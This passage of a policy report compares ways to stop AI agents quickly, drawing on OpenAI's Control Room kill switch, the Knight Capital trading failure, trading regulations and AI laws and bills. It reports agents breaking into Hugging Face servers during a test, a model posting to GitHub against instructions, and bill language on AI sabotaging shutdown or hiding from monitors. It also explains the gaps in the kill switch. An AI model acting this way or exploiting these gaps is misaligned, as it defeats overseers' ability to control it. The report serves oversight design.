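OpenAI enforces the stop at the server that runs the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose the server because researchers write their own job code and change it constantly. A stop built into that code would have to work in every version. All the jobs get their model output through a much smaller set of central programs, so OpenAI can put one check there.

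The stop can take up to 35 seconds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that the delay comes from caching. The engines handle too many requests to check permission for each one separately, so they briefly reuse recent permissions. A permission granted just before the stop order can therefore remain valid for a short time after it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

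Control Room also fails closed, meaning that the engines reject every request if the service goes down. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it, but one technical fault could halt all of OpenAI's research at once. Failing closed is reasonable for most research jobs, which can stop without hurting anybody. It would be dangerous for the home-care company's alarm calls. OpenAI uses Control Room only for research and has other ways to take down the models that serve its customers.

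### What the switch cannot reach

A stop at the server that runs the model leaves the job's own code running, and that code may still carry out the model's earlier commands. The same code requested the identifier, so OpenAI has to prevent a stopped job from registering again under a new one.

In July the agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and cutting off the model would not have removed anything they had left there. Someone would also have had to stop every job involved, because an order covers only the jobs it lists by identifier.

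Control Room shortens the last step between a harmful act and the stop. The table uses the times from 20 September to show how much difference this would have made, assuming that Control Room had existed then and had taken its full 35 seconds.

| Who gives the stop order, and when | Stop takes effect | Time since the contact |
|---|---|---|
| A person at 12:34, after the same confusion | 12:34:35 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
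| The teams, when their 30 minutes run out | 10:32:35 | 43 minutes |
| The reviewer, on acknowledging the alert | 10:05:35 | 16 minutes |
| The monitor, on raising the alert | 10:02:35 | 13 minutes |

In the first row, Control Room saves no time because the long delay comes before the order. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would barely change any row. Having the monitor give the order would save more than two and a half hours compared with what happened.

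### Letting the monitor give the order

Control Room makes this possible because it accepts orders from monitoring programs as well as from people. The Indian Express reports that the monitoring system may stop a job, depending on the details and severity of the problem. This is a step towards OpenAI's goal of fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, but a responder still cannot tell from it which alerts will lead to an automatic stop, which is the first thing they need to know after September.

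The case for automatic stops depends on how many would be false alarms, and OpenAI has not published that number. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company also has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room and has not provided independent tests of its performance.

The closest available figures are for the older monitor for coding agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that this monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, led to alerts of moderate severity, and many of these came from deliberate tests. None led to an alert at the highest level.

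An automatic stop reserved for the highest level would therefore have interrupted no one in those five months. This is some evidence that false stops would be rare, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a severe case, because it never reported one. The newer monitoring also covers training runs, where agents have more reason to look for ways around their restrictions, so it may raise alarms more often.

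OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each quarter how many of its highest-priority alerts were false, how many led to a stop, and how long passed between the alert and each stop.

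## Automated trading: a time limit and a responsible person in law

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule itself and can change it at any time, but firms that trade shares by computer are bound by law. Their software sends orders faster than anyone can read them, so EU law limits how long an alert may take and specifies who must monitor the software, and US law requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. The US rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million from faulty orders sent in one morning.

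### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, the program that sent orders to the exchanges, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The router's servers still held an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was full.

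In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed the missing copy.

| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system begins emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
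| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, after 97 of these emails. The eighth server starts sending child orders without end, and senior staff see a large position building up |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then start running Power Peg too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

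In hindsight, the emails gave Knight a chance to prevent all of it. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. If the first email had started a 60-minute limit, with automatic shutdown when it expired, the router would have been off by 9:01, before the market opened.

After 9:30 the staff knew something was wrong, but they had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was running. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in about a second. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight was able to build automatic shutdowns, since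 it already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

### Checks before the order, and a signature every year

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, had described a similar hypothetical failure 21 months earlier. In its example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If detection takes two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The loss would normally be smaller than the value of the orders, but the reasoning is the same as in the exposure formula.

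Rule 15c3-5 therefore requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange, which is in effect an action gate. The checks must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no checks, or relied on the customers' assurances.

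The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

Better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the failure on the eighth server. Knight's first assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Later reviews left the same gap. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded by fixing that particular fault. Signing a certificate each year gives an executive a reason to ask questions, but the certificate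 is only as reliable as the review behind it. A company that wants a similar certificate for its AI agents could require it to report the results of the latest full drill, including how long each stage took.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times as large, so it gave Knight a much stronger reason than the fine did to have better controls.

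Rule 15c3-5 may soon change slightly because the SEC proposed in June 2026 to abolish Rule 611, a separate rule about the prices at which exchanges may carry out trades. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the provisions that would need amending because they refer to the rules being abolished. Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the proposal would probably leave the checks and the yearly certificate unchanged.

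### Five seconds for the alert

The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since January 2018. The table compares them with the US rule on each of the five parts of a stopping rule.

| Part | EU regulation | US Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Limits on price, order size, order value, number of messages and repeated executions; signs of disorderly trading | Orders above a credit or capital limit, or apparent mistakes |
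| Time limit | Five seconds from the event to the alert; action "as soon as possible" | None for a human response, because the check comes before the order |
| Owner | The trader in charge of the algorithm, and a separate risk function | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls |
| Stop | Block the order, disable the trading system or cancel all unexecuted orders | Refuse the order |
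| Restart | A designated member of staff, after an automatic disabling | Not specified |

After an alert, the European Commission requires firms only to have a process for acting as soon as possible, and the regulation's preamble adds that this depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. Neither the EU nor the US sets a numerical time limit for this response. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000, and the remaining 44 minutes and 55 seconds cost more than $450 million.

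The regulation allows more time for alerts about harm that takes longer to detect. Market manipulation, for example, may only become visible when someone compares many trades. The surveillance system has until the start of the next trading day to produce these alerts, or until the end of that day if people do part of the work.

Two people or teams have to watch the trading as it happens. One is the trader in charge of the algorithm, who knows what it should be doing but may want it to continue. The other is a risk function that does not report to the trader and has the authority to challenge them. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in a 2026 briefing that the head of a trading desk is not independent enough for the second role. It also rules out an IT department, because it lacks the power to challenge a trader. Knight had relied mainly on its technology team during the crisis.

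"Kill functionality" is the regulation's term for a firm's ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange to which it is connected. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the provision as applicable, with no known changes. Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to this function or be able to reach someone who does. Firms must also test their contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends. These requirements cover several of the conditions of ownership, but the regulation does not specify who must use the function in response to which alert.

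Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have removed Knight's unwanted positions, because those trades had already executed. Another provision, which fits Knight's fault better, requires firms to count how many times a trading strategy has been applied. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm chooses that number, so a high limit could still permit a large loss.

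After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, regulators across the EU examined how firms check their orders. According to ESMA (2026), they found that most firms had the checks but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The resulting briefing is not binding. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. ESMA recommends requiring an active step, such as re-entering the order's details, so that traders don't dismiss soft blocks out of habit. It also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, in case the trading program is stuck in a loop.

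### Halting the whole market

Exchanges can also stop everyone's trading at once. Since 2013, US exchanges have used three thresholds, based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same cut-off |
| 20% | No more trading that day |

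Everyone knows in advance how large a fall will stop trading and for how long, and nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified. The halt gives traders time to read the news, find money and decide whether they still want to sell. The market reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

The main objection to halt rules is that traders may sell faster as a halt approaches, because they fear being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a theoretical model to show how it could arise. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, published in 2024. In their model, the mere existence of a halt rule makes prices more volatile and so more likely to reach the threshold.

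China's experience fits the theory. On 4 January 2016 the country introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% fall and a closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about China's currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the halts were probably not the only cause of the falls.

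The American evidence is more favourable. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the March 2020 halts, concluded that they had calmed the market, and recommended keeping the thresholds. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the halts.

Customers could rush to claim refunds if they learned that a company's AI agent stops paying them at a certain daily total. Exchanges publish their thresholds because thousands of independent traders need to plan around them. The company has no such reason to publish its limit, so it can tell only the limit's owner and the staff who maintain the rule.

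Market halts also end after a fixed time, which would be a bad rule for most agents. A halt is meant to interrupt a panic, and 15 minutes may be enough for that. But if Knight's router had paused for 15 minutes, it would then have gone on sending the same faulty orders.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router, so nothing checked the orders it sent out. An agent's actions should pass a check at the last point the company controls, such as the payment system. The simplest check compares what goes out with what came in. Knight made about 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders, and a program could have detected that mismatch without any information about Power Peg. A refund agent with 212 approved claims should pay no more than 212 refunds. The comparison is less useful for an open-ended task such as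 "find us a cheaper supplier", because nobody knows in advance how many emails the agent should send.

EU firms must also be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Otherwise, a firm might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program. At Knight, the account with the unexplained positions mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. A company whose agents share one login would have the same trouble tracing an action to a particular agent.

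ESMA expects a trading firm to be able to suspend a purchased algorithm without the supplier's consent. The same rule can apply to AI agents, since a retailer can revoke its agent's ordering credential without asking the model's supplier. The requirement for independent monitoring is harder to apply. A bank has a risk department, but a small shop might have to ask its bookkeeper to check the agent's refunds once a day, which would catch a slow fault but not a fast one.

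Other parts of the trading rules depend on orders being uniform. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up thousands of them and compare the total with a dollar limit. An agent might send 40 emails, edit 12 files and pay three invoices in an hour, and no natural unit covers all of these. The company can set a separate rate cap for each kind of action, but it has to think of each kind in advance. A firm-wide capital limit, by contrast, catches any fault that builds up a large enough position, even one nobody foresaw.

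Cancelling is easier in trading too. Exchanges have a standard way to withdraw orders that have not yet traded, and a firm knows every exchange it is connected to. An AI agent's unfinished work may be spread across an email service, a cloud company and a supplier's website, each with its own way of cancelling requests or none at all. A trading firm can also partly reverse a completed trade by selling what it bought. Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If a company's agent leaks customers' medical records, the company cannot undo the leak.

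Testing gives less assurance about AI agents than about conventional trading programs. EU trading firms must test each year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed a lagging screen like Knight's. A conventional trading program usually responds the same way to the same input, but an AI agent may not, as OpenAI found when it replayed its model's misbehaviour. The difference is shrinking because some firms now use AI models to generate the signals their trading programs act on. ESMA warns these firms that many small adjustments can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

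Lawmakers could copy the five-second limit for an agent's countable triggers, such as a payment above a set sum, because the software can record when the agent crosses the threshold. The limit would be hard to enforce for judged triggers, such as an agent gradually drifting from its task, because two reviewers could disagree by an hour about when the agent went wrong, and a regulator could not prove that an alert was late. For judged triggers, the legal limit should run from the alert to the human decision, and the agent should stop by default if nobody decides in time.

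## What AI laws and bills require

None of the AI laws that Perez surveyed sets a limit in seconds or minutes for stopping an AI system, whereas EU law requires a trading firm's software to raise an alert within five seconds. The survey covers forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, which means they let an authority order a halt, or require a company to carry one out or build in the ability to do so. Four of those seven requirements apply to a service, a use or a flow of content, and leave the AI system itself running.

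Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. A voluntary agreement that the president and six companies signed in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

The table compares the seven binding laws and one bill before the US Congress with the five parts of a stopping rule. The "provider" supplies the AI system and the "deployer" uses it.

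| Law | Trigger | Time limit for the stop | Owner | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk | None | Trained overseers with authority | A "stop" button or similar; suspension of use | Nothing |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | None | The head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown | Nothing |
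| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | None | The science minister | An order to end the breach | Nothing |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | A serious incident | "Promptly" | The developer and provider, or a state agency | Suspension or recall | An agency may require a reassessment |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider discovers illegal content | "Promptly" | The provider, then regulators | Stop producing and sending the content | Nothing |
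| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider discovers a major security threat | None | The provider, then regulators | Limit or stop the service | Nothing |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee's version can no longer mark its output as AI-made | 96 hours | The provider | Revoke the licence | Nothing |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The government finds that a serious incident has occurred | None | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown | Nothing |

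The only response-time limit stated in hours is in California's rule on labelling AI-made content. That limit does not concern agents that are doing harm, and the system keeps running wherever else the provider has licensed it.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can make it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out where its system can safely halt. The bank's agent, for example, can safely halt between two customers. Perez adds that a safe state for an agent depends on which enforcement point someone used and what they preserved there.

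Article 26(2) comes closest to requiring a named owner. In the text given in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An owner needs most of these things, but the article does not require deployers to make anyone responsible for a particular trigger or to ensure that an alert can reach the overseer in time. On this wording alone, a company could appoint a well-qualified overseer who is unavailable when the agent fails.

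Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline for suspending use. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the company that wants to keep using the system also decides whether the danger is serious enough to stop. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way to discover the risks of following them.

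A national regulator can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, but it may give the company up to 15 working days to comply. No public authority can shut the system down directly.

These articles do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives their original start date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

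Even then, the articles will not cover many agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the home-care company's agent might be, because the list includes systems that sort emergency calls.

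The amending law also makes the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This should simplify supervision when one company builds both the model and the agent, but it will not make an emergency stop faster. If a national regulator suspects a breach and asks the Office to step in, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

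Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power against a model that is dangerous wherever it is used, but the power is too broad for dealing with one customer's faulty agent.

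### Emergency shutdown in South Korea and Vietnam

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

This trigger does not depend on the company's own judgement, and Perez found such triggers to be rare. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that a company cannot carry out. The law also spreads the power to order shutdowns across the whole central government, so if an agent that handles medical calls failed at night, several ministries could each wait for another to act.

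South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision to fund research into how the function might work.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A state agency can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can suspend them sooner if they could cause serious harm.

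### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The text (*AI Kill Switch Act*, U.S. Congress, 2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
- It offers that system to other people or businesses.
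- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

The Secretary could order any of these measures after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

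- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind is so broad that, read literally, it could include OpenAI's long-running model posting its results on GitHub against instructions. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

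The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that no covered incident had occurred. The government could answer that the exclusion was meant for controlled tests and that the agents had left the controlled environment. Congress could settle this by adding that an incident counts as soon as it affects anyone outside the test.

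The Secretary could act only after an incident has happened, so the bill would probably not have authorised the withdrawal of Fable 5. The government ordered that withdrawal because of what a jailbreak might make possible.

The bill sets no deadline for the stop. After an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" save the model and its records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, after which the request counts as refused. The bill therefore specifies what happens when time runs out on the appeal, but sets no such default for the emergency itself. It also names no officer at the company who must act and sets no conditions for a restart.

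Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Without a deadline, the company and the government could disagree about when the company began disobeying.

In statements from the Office of Rep. Lieu, supporters make two arguments. The first is that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that escapes their control, and companies should not find out during a crisis that they can't. The second is that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. This is a weaker argument for a law because, if it is true, companies already have a reason to build a shutdown switch.

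An order binds only the company that offers the system. Perez points out that it would therefore not reach the cloud companies and other intermediaries an agent may rely on. A mistaken order could also shut down services at thousands of businesses for days before anyone reviewed the order. The bill partly accounts for this danger by requiring the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider milder measures, such as throttling or a switch to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

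By 5 October the bill had 11 cosponsors, nine Democrats and two Republicans, and the House had not voted on it, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Two failed bills in California

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any copies or modified versions they controlled. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Having the conditions in writing would have made it harder to invent reasons for waiting once an incident had begun.

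The PAUSE Act, a 2026 California bill that also failed, covered companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator read the message in context and decided what to do.

This is the most complete stopping rule among the laws and bills that Perez discusses. It sets a count that triggers an automatic pause, and it requires a person's review and a decision before the conversation resumes. A similar rule could pause the refund agent after a second suspicious payment. The chatbot is a harder case because a pause might leave a person in crisis with no reply, so the bill's value would have depended on how quickly the moderator arrived.

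### Deadlines for reporting and for stopping

AI laws do set deadlines, but nearly all of them are for telling the authorities about an incident.

| Law or bill | Deadline to report an incident | Deadline to stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | None |
| California, S.B. 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
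| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days after the company becomes aware | None |

A company can meet every reporting deadline and still stop its agents too late. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face intrusion a day after linking the intrusion to its own agents, well within all of these limits, but it did not begin stopping the tests until eight days after the break-in. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident also gives it no reason to detect the incident sooner.

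Reporting deadlines are longer than shutdown deadlines because a useful report needs an investigation, and investigators may need days to find out what an agent did. The agent has to be stopped before they know. At the refund agent's rate of $1,000 a minute, a 72-hour delay would cost $4.3 million and a 15-day delay would cost $21.6 million. None of these laws permits a company to leave an agent running while it writes the report, but none sets a deadline for stopping the agent.

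Reports could still lead to faster stops if the receiving authority had the power and expertise to act. Perez found that California's and New York's laws give the recipient no instructions for using a report and no authority to interrupt the model. California sends the reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York to an office in its financial regulator. The 24-hour warnings go to any authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, who would probably have to ask the developer what to do.

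### Missing authority or missing technology

Giving regulators more power to order a stop would help only if companies could carry out the order. Perez's study of past incidents gives some evidence on whether the regulators' power or the companies' ability has usually been missing.

Perez began with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and used 80 to develop the questions. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions separately for the other 1,400. Where their answers differed, Perez settled on one using a set of rules and personal review. Perez also removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

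In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Institutions stopped it in 209 of the other 241, for example when a company withdrew its product or a court or agency intervened. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32. Perez judged that a stop had been possible in 632 of the 972 incidents without one, but that either the authority or the technology for it was missing.

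| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Across all four types, legal or institutional authority was the missing element in 80% of cases. But for systems that acted over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

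That reversal matters most for agents, but it rests on very few relevant cases. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The vehicle and robot cases are less relevant because a robot failing to recognise a child in its path is a different problem from nobody being able to revoke a refund agent's credentials.

The 80% figure depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harm from AI-made content spread through online platforms as a lack of legal authority, reasoning that the law mainly lacked a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as missing technology instead, the share attributed to missing authority would fall from 80% to about 41%.

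The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting. The database records things that went wrong, so it probably misses many cases where someone stopped a system in time and nobody reported it. The study therefore cannot show that 80% of all AI failures go unstopped.

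Lawmakers have a reason to require a means of stopping an agent as well as the authority to order a stop. South Korea's law provides the authority to order a stop but doesn't require a means of carrying it out. The EU's Article 14 requires providers to build in a way to stop the system, but no regulator can order anyone to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would combine the authority and the means, though only for the largest companies.

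### Whether the law should fix a number

The argument for writing a limit in seconds or minutes into law is that everyone would know what compliance meant. A company could design its software and staffing around the limit, and an inspector could check compliance by comparing two log entries. If the law says "without undue delay", people can dispute after every incident whether the delay was justified. A lawyer could argue that the confusion that kept OpenAI's run going for 149 minutes on 20 September was a reasonable cause of delay, but 149 minutes would clearly breach a 30-minute legal limit.

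The main argument against a single time limit is that agents differ too much. A 30-minute limit would let the refund agent lose $30,000, and it would be too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. The same limit could force the home-care company to switch off its call-sorting agent before enough staff had arrived to take the calls. A limit that starts at the alert might also tempt companies to make their monitors less sensitive, because fewer alerts would mean fewer deadlines to miss.

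Technology also changes faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for high-risk systems will first apply in December 2027. A response-time limit in the original draft would have been more than six years old before any company had to meet it. An agency could keep the limit current by setting it in rules it revises regularly, and the AI Kill Switch Act already calls for yearly rules on shutdown capability.

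A law could instead require each company to declare its own limit for each trigger, with a start, an end and a default, and to prove in drills that it can meet them. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to state their shutdown conditions in advance. Microsoft, in its voluntary Responsible AI Standard, asks its developers to record how long it takes to turn off a feature everywhere. Companies would tend to choose generous limits. In response, a regulator could ask for the expected loss at the declared limit and compare companies that run similar agents.

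A fixed limit is easiest to defend for the time between the stop order and the agent stopping, because that time depends on engineering and nobody has to judge whether an alarm is true. OpenAI's 35 seconds shows that a large company can make this interval short. A regulator could require most agents to stop within a minute of the order, and allow longer for those that need an orderly shutdown to reach a safe state. The time a person may take to decide varies far more between agents, so each company should declare its own limit for that. If the limit passes without a decision, the agent should stop by default unless stopping would do more harm than continuing.
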